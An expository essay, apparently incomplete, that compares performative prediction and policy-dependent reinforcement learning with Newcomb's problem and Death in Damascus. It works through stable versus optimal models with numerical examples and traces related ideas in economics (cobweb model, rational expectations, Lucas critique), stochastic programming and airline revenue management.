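# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning as Newcomb-like problems

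## Background: predictions and policies that change what they face

Performative prediction is prediction whose use changes the distribution of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with the example of a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the bank's response to the prediction further raises the risk of default.

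Predictions also change outcomes outside lending. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts change where the police patrol. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, has the same problem when the people or programs around the system adjust to its behavior. Machine learning researchers began studying this as a separate subject only around 2020. By then, philosophers who study rational choice had argued for half a century about Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts a choice and arranges the rewards before the choice is made. Both groups want to know how to choose well when the situation depends partly on what kind of chooser one is.

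A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) names the first kind and illustrates it with a parable about a bank. The Last National Bank is solvent in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentions self-defeating or "suicidal" prophecies, which change behaviour so that they fail to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a modern example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route sends drivers there, which makes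 traffic heavier.

Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" more narrowly, for a belief that starts out false and becomes true. Machine learning researchers call a forecast self-fulfilling if it pushes the outcome in the direction it predicts, even if the forecast ends up wrong. Suppose the lending bank's model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default, which would have been about right at an ordinary interest rate. The bank charges a higher rate because of the forecast, which raises the chance to 15%, so the forecast is now too low. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as a failure of calibration, meaning that the forecasts do not match the frequencies that result from acting on them.

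### Training a model

A predictive model is a function that takes the known features of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns a forecast. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, usually written together as θ. Training means searching for values of θ that make the forecasts good, so the developer needs a way to score forecasts.

The score is the loss, a number that grows as the forecast gets worse. One common choice is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, a forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64 when the borrower defaults and 0.04 when the borrower repays. One borrower's outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.2 was a good forecast, so we judge forecasts by their expected loss, the average over all possible cases, weighted by probability. If one borrower in five defaults, forecasting 0.2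 for everyone has an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for forecasting 0.1.

The list of possible cases with their probabilities is the data distribution, D. Statisticians call the expected loss the risk and write it as

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D,

where z is one case (features and outcome together), ℓ is the loss and E stands for the average. Nobody knows D exactly. In practice the developer has a sample of past cases and picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the sample, a procedure that textbooks such as *Machine Learning* (2025) call empirical risk minimisation. Hardt and Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), credit an early researcher in pattern recognition, Highleyman, with proposing this substitution of a sample average for the true one, and they regard it as the step that gave rise to modern machine learning.

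All of this assumes that the distribution D stays fixed as the developer varies θ. That is a fair assumption for a model that forecasts comets, but it fails for the bank, because changing θ changes the interest rates, which in turn affect defaults. So θ affects both the bank's forecasts and the data against which the bank checks them.

Practitioners usually meet this as distribution shift, where the new data stop looking like the old data and the model's accuracy drops. They ordinarily retrain on recent data, but if the old model caused the shift, the new one will cause another. One can then look for a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own use produces, or a performatively optimal model, which does best when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. These need not be the same model.

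### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning deals with a sequence of decisions, whereas the bank's model makes a single forecast. At each step, the system making the decisions, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze, where the designer might set a reward of −1 for every time step so that the shortest way out has the highest total reward.

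A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it specifies either one action or a probability for each available action. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

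The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Its main parts are the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

In a Markov decision process, a policy affects what happens next only through the actions it selects. Suppose a car brakes at a junction, and the states describe the road at that moment. The probabilities of what happens next are the same whether the car always brakes there or does so one time in a hundred. But real drivers who have met the car before may well respond differently in those two cases. An environment is policy-dependent when its rewards or transition probabilities change with the policy deployed in it, as well as with the action taken.

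### Fixed points and equilibria

When a forecast affects its own outcome, we can look for one that remains accurate after the effect. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, which is an input that a function returns unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that an applicant's true chance of default is 10% plus half of whatever the bank forecasts. A forecast of 10% leads to a true chance of 15%, as in the case above. A forecast of 20% leads to 10% plus 10%, or 20%, so it is still accurate after the bank acts on it. A function can have several fixed points, or it can have none, like the function that adds one to every number.

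A closely related idea in game theory, the study of choices by several people whose results depend on one another, is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone driver who switches to the right will crash. So is everyone driving on the right. Each strategy in an equilibrium is a best response to the others, which makes the equilibrium a fixed point. If every player works out a best response to what the others are doing, they can all keep their current strategies.

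An equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both refuse, even though both would prefer that they both cooperate. Similarly, a model can suit the data it has produced even when a different model would have produced better data.

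### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick described it again in a guest contribution to Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. Before the person chooses, the being makes its prediction and fills the boxes. It puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that the person will take only that box. It leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the person will take both or decide at random.

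One argument for taking only the second box is that people who do so almost always leave with $1 million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the second box or it isn't, the person's choice can't change that, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second alone. Of the first 148 letters from readers to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 taking both. Most of the rest held that the situation was impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed some form of cheating.

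The two leading theories of rational choice disagree in the same way. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the strongest evidence of a good outcome, weighing each possible outcome by its probability given that one performs the act. Since taking only the second box is strong evidence that the million is inside, the theory recommends doing so.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would do most to bring about a good outcome, and ignores any correlation between act and outcome that is not due to the act's effects. By the time of the choice, the person cannot change what is in the boxes, so the theory favours taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a rational agent should prefer an efficacious act to an auspicious one when the two differ.

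Nozick supported the causal side with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. It would be absurd for him to choose baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene, since his career cannot change who his father was. Nozick did not think this settled the matter. He wrote that anyone who uses a clear case to decide an unclear one must also explain why the second is less clear, and he asked the same of people who would take one box. They usually object that people who follow causal theory end up poorer. Its defenders reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd situation that rewards irrationality.

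Death in Damascus is a harder case for causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the story from older literature. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that it is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day, as scheduled in its appointment book. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how the book works. It was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and he will die only if it names the city he is in. He must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

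Causal theory gives him no steady answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that if he is sure he will go to Aleppo, he must also be sure that Death will be there, so staying in Damascus would save him. If he is sure he will stay, fleeing would save him. Neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither is still best on the supposition that he has made it. Evidential theory does give a steady answer. According to *death in damascus*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a man who follows it expects to die whichever city he chooses, so he picks the more comfortable one.

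### What the bank has in common with the predictor

In both the bank's case and Newcomb's, what the agent faces depends on its general rule as well as on the single act. The predictor fills the second box according to what sort of chooser it expects, and the bank's loan records come from the interest rates its present model has set for all its applicants. An analyst who compares two new models on those records is in roughly the same position as Newcomb's chooser in front of the closed boxes, because the records are fixed and the choice between the models will not change them. But the bank will deploy one of the two models, and its next records will depend on which one.

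The likeness is limited because a high interest rate is an ordinary cause of default, whereas taking both boxes does not cause the second to be empty. In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the box's contents are linked by the person's disposition, which the predictor detects beforehand and which later produces the choice. Some causal decision theorists accept that this disposition matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconciliation on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the problem arises, but irrational to take one box when the time comes.

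Versions of Newcomb's problem also differ in what the predictor predicts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), point out that in most versions it predicts the act with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this. In their version, the predictor responds to the policy, including any probabilities it assigns to acts. They think this suits software better, because someone who has a program's source code knows those probabilities even if the program acts more or less at random. A Newcomb-like problem, in this sense, is a decision problem whose outcome depends on the agent's policy or disposition as well as on the act performed.

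The main example uses ordinary drivers instead of a supernatural predictor. Suppose a manufacturer tests a self-driving car by randomly setting it each morning to drive either carefully or aggressively, and other drivers cannot tell which. The trial would probably favour careful driving, since the fall in accidents should outweigh the longer journeys. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, as human drivers have reportedly already done to timid autonomous vehicles. Journeys become much longer than the trial suggested, and part of the safety benefit disappears. The manufacturer needed to know what happens when other drivers expect a car to be careful, but the trial measured careful driving only when they could not predict it.

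## Stable models and optimal models

The bank's loan records and the car manufacturer's trial are both flawed because they describe how people respond to something other than the model about to go into use. Perdomo and colleagues formalize this problem by treating the data as a function of the model. Their distribution map D takes each setting θ of the model's parameters to D(θ), the distribution of cases that follows once that model is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

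### What the distribution map assumes

For the bank, each θ amounts to a schedule of interest rates, and D(θ) describes the applicants and their repayments under that schedule. The definition does not specify why the data change. Higher rates may make loans harder to repay, or applicants may rearrange their finances to look safer. Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) causally, as the distribution that would result from intervening to set the parameters to θ. It therefore captures a model's effects but not anything merely correlated with the choice of model.

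The map simplifies the world. It has no memory, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, so a given model always leads to the same distribution, whatever model the bank used before. It also ignores other causes of change, such as a recession. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) adds that the map describes only the state in which people have finished adjusting. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a lending model. The map also allows for people responding to the model's exact parameters, although most people would see only its forecasts.

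### Two ways to judge a model

The performative risk counts both of a model's effects, on the forecasts and on the data used to score them:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

This is the loss that the bank would actually incur with the model in use. To separate the two effects, Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(θ, θ′) = Risk(θ′, D(θ)),

which is the expected loss of the model θ′ on the data produced by deploying θ. They put the deployed model first, whereas *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) puts it second.

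A model θ is performatively stable if, for every rival θ′,

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′).

It is performatively optimal if, for every rival θ′,

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′).

The left-hand sides are the same, so the two tests differ only in the data on which they evaluate the rival model. The test for stability uses data that the present model produced, while the test for optimality uses data that the rival would produce and so accounts for the rival's effect on the data.

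The decoupled risks form a grid, with a row for each deployed model and a column for each scored model. The diagonal contains each model's performative risk. A stable model's diagonal entry is the lowest in its row, and an optimal model's is the lowest on the diagonal. Neither property implies the other, although an optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can collect data under its present model, fit the best model to those data, and see whether the new one does any better. This takes only one row of the grid, which is all that a single deployment reveals, whereas optimality depends on the whole diagonal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no model has a lower loss on the data that a stable model produces, even if some other model would have a much lower loss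 once in use.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin can stand for any yes-or-no outcome, such as default. Before each flip, the forecaster sees a clue X, which is either 1 or −1, and gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, where θ is between 0 and 1. The true probability of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the strength of the clue by itself, and ε measures how far the forecast moves the outcome toward the forecast value. The loss is again the squared error, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

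If heads has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. Suppose that θ is the deployed model and we score θ′ on its data. Then p is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X and f is 1/2 + θ′X. Since X² is always 1, the decoupled risk is the same for both values of the clue:

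DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ′)².

To find the stable model, we hold θ fixed and vary θ′. The last term disappears when θ′ = μ + εθ, so that is the best fit to the data. The model is stable if the best fit is the model already in use, which means that θ = μ + εθ, or

θ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, we set θ′ equal to θ before varying anything. The formula becomes

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

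Its slope is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. As long as ε is below 1/2, the risk is lowest where the slope is zero, at

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The table below gives the results when μ and ε are both 0.2. The first row is for a model that relies on the clue alone and ignores the effect of forecasts.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
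| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts exactly match the coin's chance of heads. The optimal model overstates that chance by almost seven percentage points but still has a lower loss, because its more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable. The stable model's loss of 0.1875 comes entirely from uncertainty about the flip. Under the optimal model, that uncertainty contributes 0.1789 to the loss, and the forecast's inaccuracy adds 0.0044.

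So a performatively optimal model can be miscalibrated even when a calibrated one is available, which is a problem for anyone who pays forecasters according to their scores. The error can also go the other way. If ε is −0.2, so that a higher forecast makes the outcome less likely, the optimal model forecasts 0.643 when the true probability is 0.671, because forecasts closer to 1/2 make the coin more predictable.

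*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) divides any model's performative risk into two parts. The first is how much worse the model does than the best-fitting model on the data that result from its own deployment. The second is how hard those data are to predict. The first part is zero for a stable model, but the definition of stability doesn't require the second part to be low.

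The stable and optimal models can also trade places as the source of the data. These are the decoupled risks:

| | Loss of stable model | Loss of optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Data from stable model | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Data from optimal model | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

In both rows, the stable model has the lower loss, so an analyst with a fixed set of records would prefer it, whichever model had produced them. But a forecaster who deploys the stable model has a loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.1833 for one who deploys the optimal model. Newcomb's problem has the same pattern, except that in the coin example the choice of model causes the difference in the data.

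If a forecaster deployed the optimal model and then retrained on the resulting data, the best fit would be θ = 0.267, and deploying that model would raise the performative risk from 0.1833 to 0.1860.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means moving the data to a distribution on which the model has a lower loss. A forecaster who switches from the stable model to the optimal one gives up 0.0069 in fit to the present data and gains 0.0111 from the change in the data. On a larger scale, a video site can learn what its visitors like or push them toward videos that suit its own objectives.

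For the coin, the two standards agree only if ε is zero. A stable model that forecasts every case perfectly is also optimal, because squared loss cannot be below zero. The two standards can therefore differ only if the forecasts affect the data and some error remains.

### How far apart the two can be

The coin's stable model costs the forecaster very little. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this holds more generally for the parameters, under certain conditions. Every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

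‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where the left-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters.

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Changing the parameters by a distance d must change the data distribution by at most εd, measured by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the shortest average distance one could carry the earth to turn one pile into the other.

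L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data, so moving a case by a distance of 1 changes any model's loss on it by at most L. The last constant, γ, measures the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upward as the parameters change. A model at distance d from the best fit has an average loss at least γd²/2 higher than the best fit's.

The proof compares what the optimal model loses in fit with what it can gain by changing the data. Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models.

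1. On the stable model's data, the stable model is the best fit, so the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher.
2. Deploying the optimal model instead changes the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd.
3. The optimal model must make up all the lost ground, because its performative risk is no higher than the stable model's. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

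The bound applies whether or not retraining reaches the stable model, and even if there are several stable or optimal models. It can be loose. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L and γ are both 2, so the two models can be at most 0.4 apart, while the actual distance is 0.083.

Perdomo and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference in performative risk, 2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ, where L_θ limits how quickly the loss changes with the parameters. For the coin, L_θ is 3 and the bound is 1.36, while the actual difference is 0.004. The bound is too loose to be informative here, since a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a risk of only 0.25.

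These bounds are most useful when people respond weakly to the model. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that without such conditions, stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily far apart.

### Stable models with high risk

A small change to the coin example can make the stable model the worst one. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic set μ to zero, so the clue is uninformative unless the forecaster uses it. Forecasting 1/2 every time (θ = 0) is then stable, because heads comes up half the time. But the performative risk is 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ², so if ε is above 1/2, the risk falls as θ moves away from zero.

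Suppose ε is 0.8 and the forecaster chooses θ = 0.5. This model predicts heads with certainty when X is 1 and tails with certainty when X is −1. Its predictions come true 90% of the time, so its risk is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the stable model. But retraining would undo this advantage, because the best fit to the new data is θ = 0.4, the next is 0.32, and so on toward zero.

The gap can be as large as one likes, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove with a similar example. In one dimension, the data consist of a single number z, which always equals εθ, and θ can be anywhere from −R to R. The loss is

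−βθz + γθ²/2.

The first term rewards a model for having θ and z large and on the same side of zero, and the second charges it for a large θ. If the deployed model is θ = 0, then z is also 0 and only the charge remains, so θ = 0 is the best fit and therefore stable. Replacing z with εθ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε > γ/(2β), the number in brackets is negative, so the stable model has the highest risk and the optimal models are at the two ends of the range. For example, if β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and R = 10, the stable model has a risk of 0 and the optimal models have a risk of −30 (a negative loss is a gain). If R is 100 instead, the optimal models have a risk of −3,000.

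The distance bound still holds here, but it excludes no model, because L is βR, which makes the bound 1.6R for these values, and every model is within R of zero. Retraining also converges for these values, so a developer who relied on it would end up with the worst model in the range.

In another of their examples, the forecast affects how much the outcome varies. The outcome has a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast θ, and the loss is half the squared error. The stable forecast is μ, whatever the value of ε, because the mean is always the best fit. The optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²). If μ is 10 and ε is 1, the stable model forecasts 10 with a risk of 50, and the optimal model forecasts 5 with a risk of 25.

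These examples were constructed to show what can go wrong. Miller and colleagues also ran simulations that compared forms of retraining with methods that search for the optimal model directly. In a regression task with a sensitivity of 0.01, retraining reached a stable model with close to the lowest possible risk. With a sensitivity of 100, retraining made no progress, and the direct methods did considerably better.

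A second comparison used a lending simulator in which applicants change their features to look safer. The direct methods were clearly more accurate, even at a sensitivity of 0.0001. This result is weaker evidence against stability. When applicants change so little, the data should hardly depend on the model and the two standards should nearly agree, so the retraining methods may simply have been slower to find a good model.

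A low performative risk is not always desirable either. In another example from Miller and colleagues, each person has a positive feature x, the model forecasts θx, and the person's outcome is random with a mean of exactly θx. Every model is therefore stable. But the outcomes vary more as θ rises, so the optimal model is θ = 0, which forecasts zero for everyone and is always right. Miller and colleagues mention students who stop studying because a model predicts that they will do badly in an exam. If the outcomes were exam scores, the optimal model would correctly predict that every student will score zero, because its prediction would cause them to do so.

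The loss in that example measures only forecasting error. A developer who also cares about outcomes could add a penalty for bad ones, as Miller and colleagues suggest for a bank that wants fewer defaults. The penalty can change which model is optimal, but not which models are stable. Testing whether a model is stable means comparing its loss with other models' losses on the same data, and the penalty adds the same amount to each of those losses. A bank that just keeps retraining will therefore choose the same models with or without the penalty.

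## The same problem in economics and stochastic optimisation

Economists recognised this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and a wide enough audience would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Suppose a ministry forecasts a high wheat price, so farmers sow more wheat and the price falls. The ministry could allow for this reaction and publish a lower figure, but then farmers would react to that figure instead.

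Morgenstern illustrated the circle with Sherlock Holmes, who tries to escape from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end. The man in Damascus has the same difficulty when he tries to avoid the city written in Death's appointment book.

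### When a published forecast can be correct

In 1954 three scholars replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

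Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast adds 0.4 points to her share for each point it is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will win 52.8%, so the pollster would have to publish 53.3% to be right. Grunberg and Modigliani would call 52% a correct private prediction, since it holds only if the pollster keeps it secret, and 53.3% a correct public one.

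In general, let the forecast f be a number between 0 and 1, such as a share of the vote, and let R(f) be the outcome after people hear the forecast.

1. Take the gap between outcome and forecast, R(f) − f.
2. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so the gap is zero or positive.
3. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so the gap is zero or negative.
4. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap cannot go from positive to negative without being zero somewhere. A forecast with a gap of zero is correct.

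Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Steps 2 and 3 require the outcome to have a lowest and a highest possible value. Without such limits, people could react so that the outcome was always one unit above the forecast. Step 4 requires the outcome to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose no driver uses a bridge when the forecast is that at least half of them will, and every driver uses it when the forecast is lower, so that no forecast is correct.

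Simon's use of continuous variables drew criticism because voters come in whole numbers, so a real vote share moves in small jumps. The jumps matter little if voters change their minds at different forecasts, because some forecast will still be nearly right. They matter more when many people act at the same cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who intervene when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, which makes the patient's chance of falling ill jump at that level.

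Even with continuity, there may be several correct forecasts. If the bandwagon effect is strong enough, a pollster could correctly announce a win for either candidate, because the announcement would decide the election.

The forecaster also has to know R. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this includes knowing how much sellers believe the forecast, because each degree of belief leads to a different price (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). So a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it.

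Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, was more pessimistic. In his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions affect the data. The bridge example does not contradict this result, because the forecaster in the proof can choose among forecasts at random.

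### Cobwebs, rational expectations and the Lucas critique

A forecaster who does not know R could publish a forecast, see what price results, and publish that price as the next forecast. Economists had already studied this loop in the cobweb model, which they used to explain why the prices of crops and livestock swing up and down. Farmers decide how much to plant months before they sell, and in the simplest version of the model they expect last year's price to continue. After a year of high prices they plant too much and the price falls, so the next year they plant too little and it rises again. The model is named after the path of prices and quantities, which looks like a cobweb on a graph of supply and demand.

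Suppose farmers grow one tonne for each euro of the forecast price, and each tonne lowers the market price by 50 cents from a maximum of €10. Then

price = 10 − 0.5 × forecast.

If the first forecast is 0, farmers grow nothing and the price is 10. A forecast of 10 leads to a price of 5, a forecast of 5 leads to 7.5, and the next two prices are 6.25 and 6.875. Each refit halves the error and reverses its direction, so the forecasts approach the correct value of 6.67.

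The model here is a single number, and the best fit to last year's data is last year's price. A forecast of 6.67 leads to a price of 6.67, so it is performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, because its error is zero.

If each tonne lowers the price by €1 instead, the price is 10 minus the forecast. A forecast of 5 would be correct, but a forecaster who starts at 0 will alternate between 0 and 10 forever. If each tonne lowers the price by €1.50, the correct forecast is 4, and a forecaster who starts at 3 gets prices of 5.5, 1.75 and 7.38, each further from 4 than the last. A correct forecast exists in all three markets, but refitting reaches it only in the first, where the price moves by less than the forecast does. The general theorem on when retraining converges has a similar condition.

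In 1964 Rothschild added public forecasts to a cobweb market. According to Palacio-Vera, he found that with a perfect forecast the price settles in smaller and smaller swings if the market is stable to begin with, but with an imperfect forecast the price never reaches equilibrium.

John Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected to how the cobweb model treats farmers. If prices alternated between high and low, a farmer who noticed could profit by planting heavily when the others planted little. As more farmers did this, the cycle would shrink, so the cobweb model would stop fitting once people acted on it.

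Muth proposed that economists instead assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts agree on average with the predictions of the economist's model. In the first market, farmers would expect a price of 6.67, because any other forecast would be wrong once they had acted on it. Bad weather could still move the price, but no one could predict in which direction. The assumption puts the market at the fixed point from the start, but does not explain how farmers who do not know the equation would get there.

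In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) applied similar reasoning to the models governments used to choose policies. In past records, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might hope to reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise. Lucas argued that such a pattern depends on what firms and workers expect, so it breaks down when the government acts on it. Once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment does not stay down.

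In the terms of the previous section, the government is judging a new policy on data that the old policy produced. Lucas proposed estimating what a policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and using these estimates to predict how people would respond to each policy. A bank that did the same for its borrowers would be estimating the distribution map, and could then compare models by their performative risk before deploying them.

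### Decisions that change the uncertainty

The same problem arises in stochastic programming, a field dating from the 1950s that studies decisions made before some uncertain quantity is known. The standard method is to list the possible futures with their probabilities and find the decision with the lowest expected cost. This assumes that the uncertainty is exogenous, meaning that the decision does not affect it. Uncertainty that the decision does affect is called endogenous or decision-dependent, and Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018) describe two main kinds in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse*.

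In the first kind, decisions change probabilities. Hellemo and colleagues mention a dam whose design affects the chance that it will break. Suppose the chance is 10% without reinforcement, spending x million on reinforcement divides it by 1 + x, and a break would cost 90 million. The expected total cost in millions is then

x + 9/(1 + x),

which is lowest at x = 2, where it is 5. A planner who treats the probability as fixed will always choose x = 0, because reinforcement then looks like pure expense, and the expected cost will be 9. Evidence from well-built dams would not help. If dams with x = 2 break 3.3% of the time, this planner will conclude that the risk is low and that the next dam needs no reinforcement. Spending nothing is the stable choice here, and spending 2 million is the optimal one.

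In the second kind, decisions change when the planner learns something. One of the examples in *A class of stochastic programs with decision dependent random elements* (Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff, 1998) is a manufacturer that learns what a product costs to make only by making it. *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs* (Goel and Grossmann, 2005) describes a gas company that learns the properties of a field only after installing a platform there. Planners usually draw the possible futures as a tree that branches whenever they learn something. The company cannot draw this tree in advance, because its own decisions determine where the branches are. A bank has the same difficulty, since it learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

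The first kind is the closer match to performative prediction. Its objective is the expected cost of a decision under the probabilities that the decision produces, which is performative risk with a decision in place of a model. Hellemo and colleagues credit Ahmed (2000) with the first attempt to model the link between decision and probability explicitly, and they found that researchers had given this kind of problem little attention. Part of the reason is that expected cost multiplies probabilities by costs, and when both depend on the decision, the product may not be convex. A search can then get stuck at a decision that is better than similar decisions but not the best overall.

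### The spiral-down effect

Refitting can also make decisions steadily worse. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) studied an airline that sells the same seats at a low and a high fare. It must decide how many seats to hold back for high-fare customers, a number called the protection level.

1. The airline sets the protection level from its estimate of demand for high-fare tickets.
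2. It sells low-fare tickets until only the protected seats are left. Some customers who would have paid the high fare buy low-fare tickets while they can.
3. The airline records fewer high-fare sales and takes this as a sign of weak demand.
4. It protects fewer seats on the next flight, so low-fare tickets stay on sale longer and even more customers buy them.

A conference abstract with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives a numerical example. A plane has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will pay only the low fare arrive first, then 50 flexible customers who will pay either, then 50 who buy only high-fare tickets. The airline's model leaves out the flexible customers and assumes 75 low-fare customers followed by 75 high-fare ones.

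The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard formula. Selling a seat now brings in 0.7 for certain, while holding it brings in 1 if a high-fare customer turns up, so holding it earns more on average if the chance of that is above 70%. With average demand of 75, the rule gives a protection level of 70. The best level is 95, because flexible customers will pay the high fare if the low-fare tickets have sold out before they arrive. If each group were exactly its average size, the airline would earn 98.5 at the best level and 91 at a level of 70.

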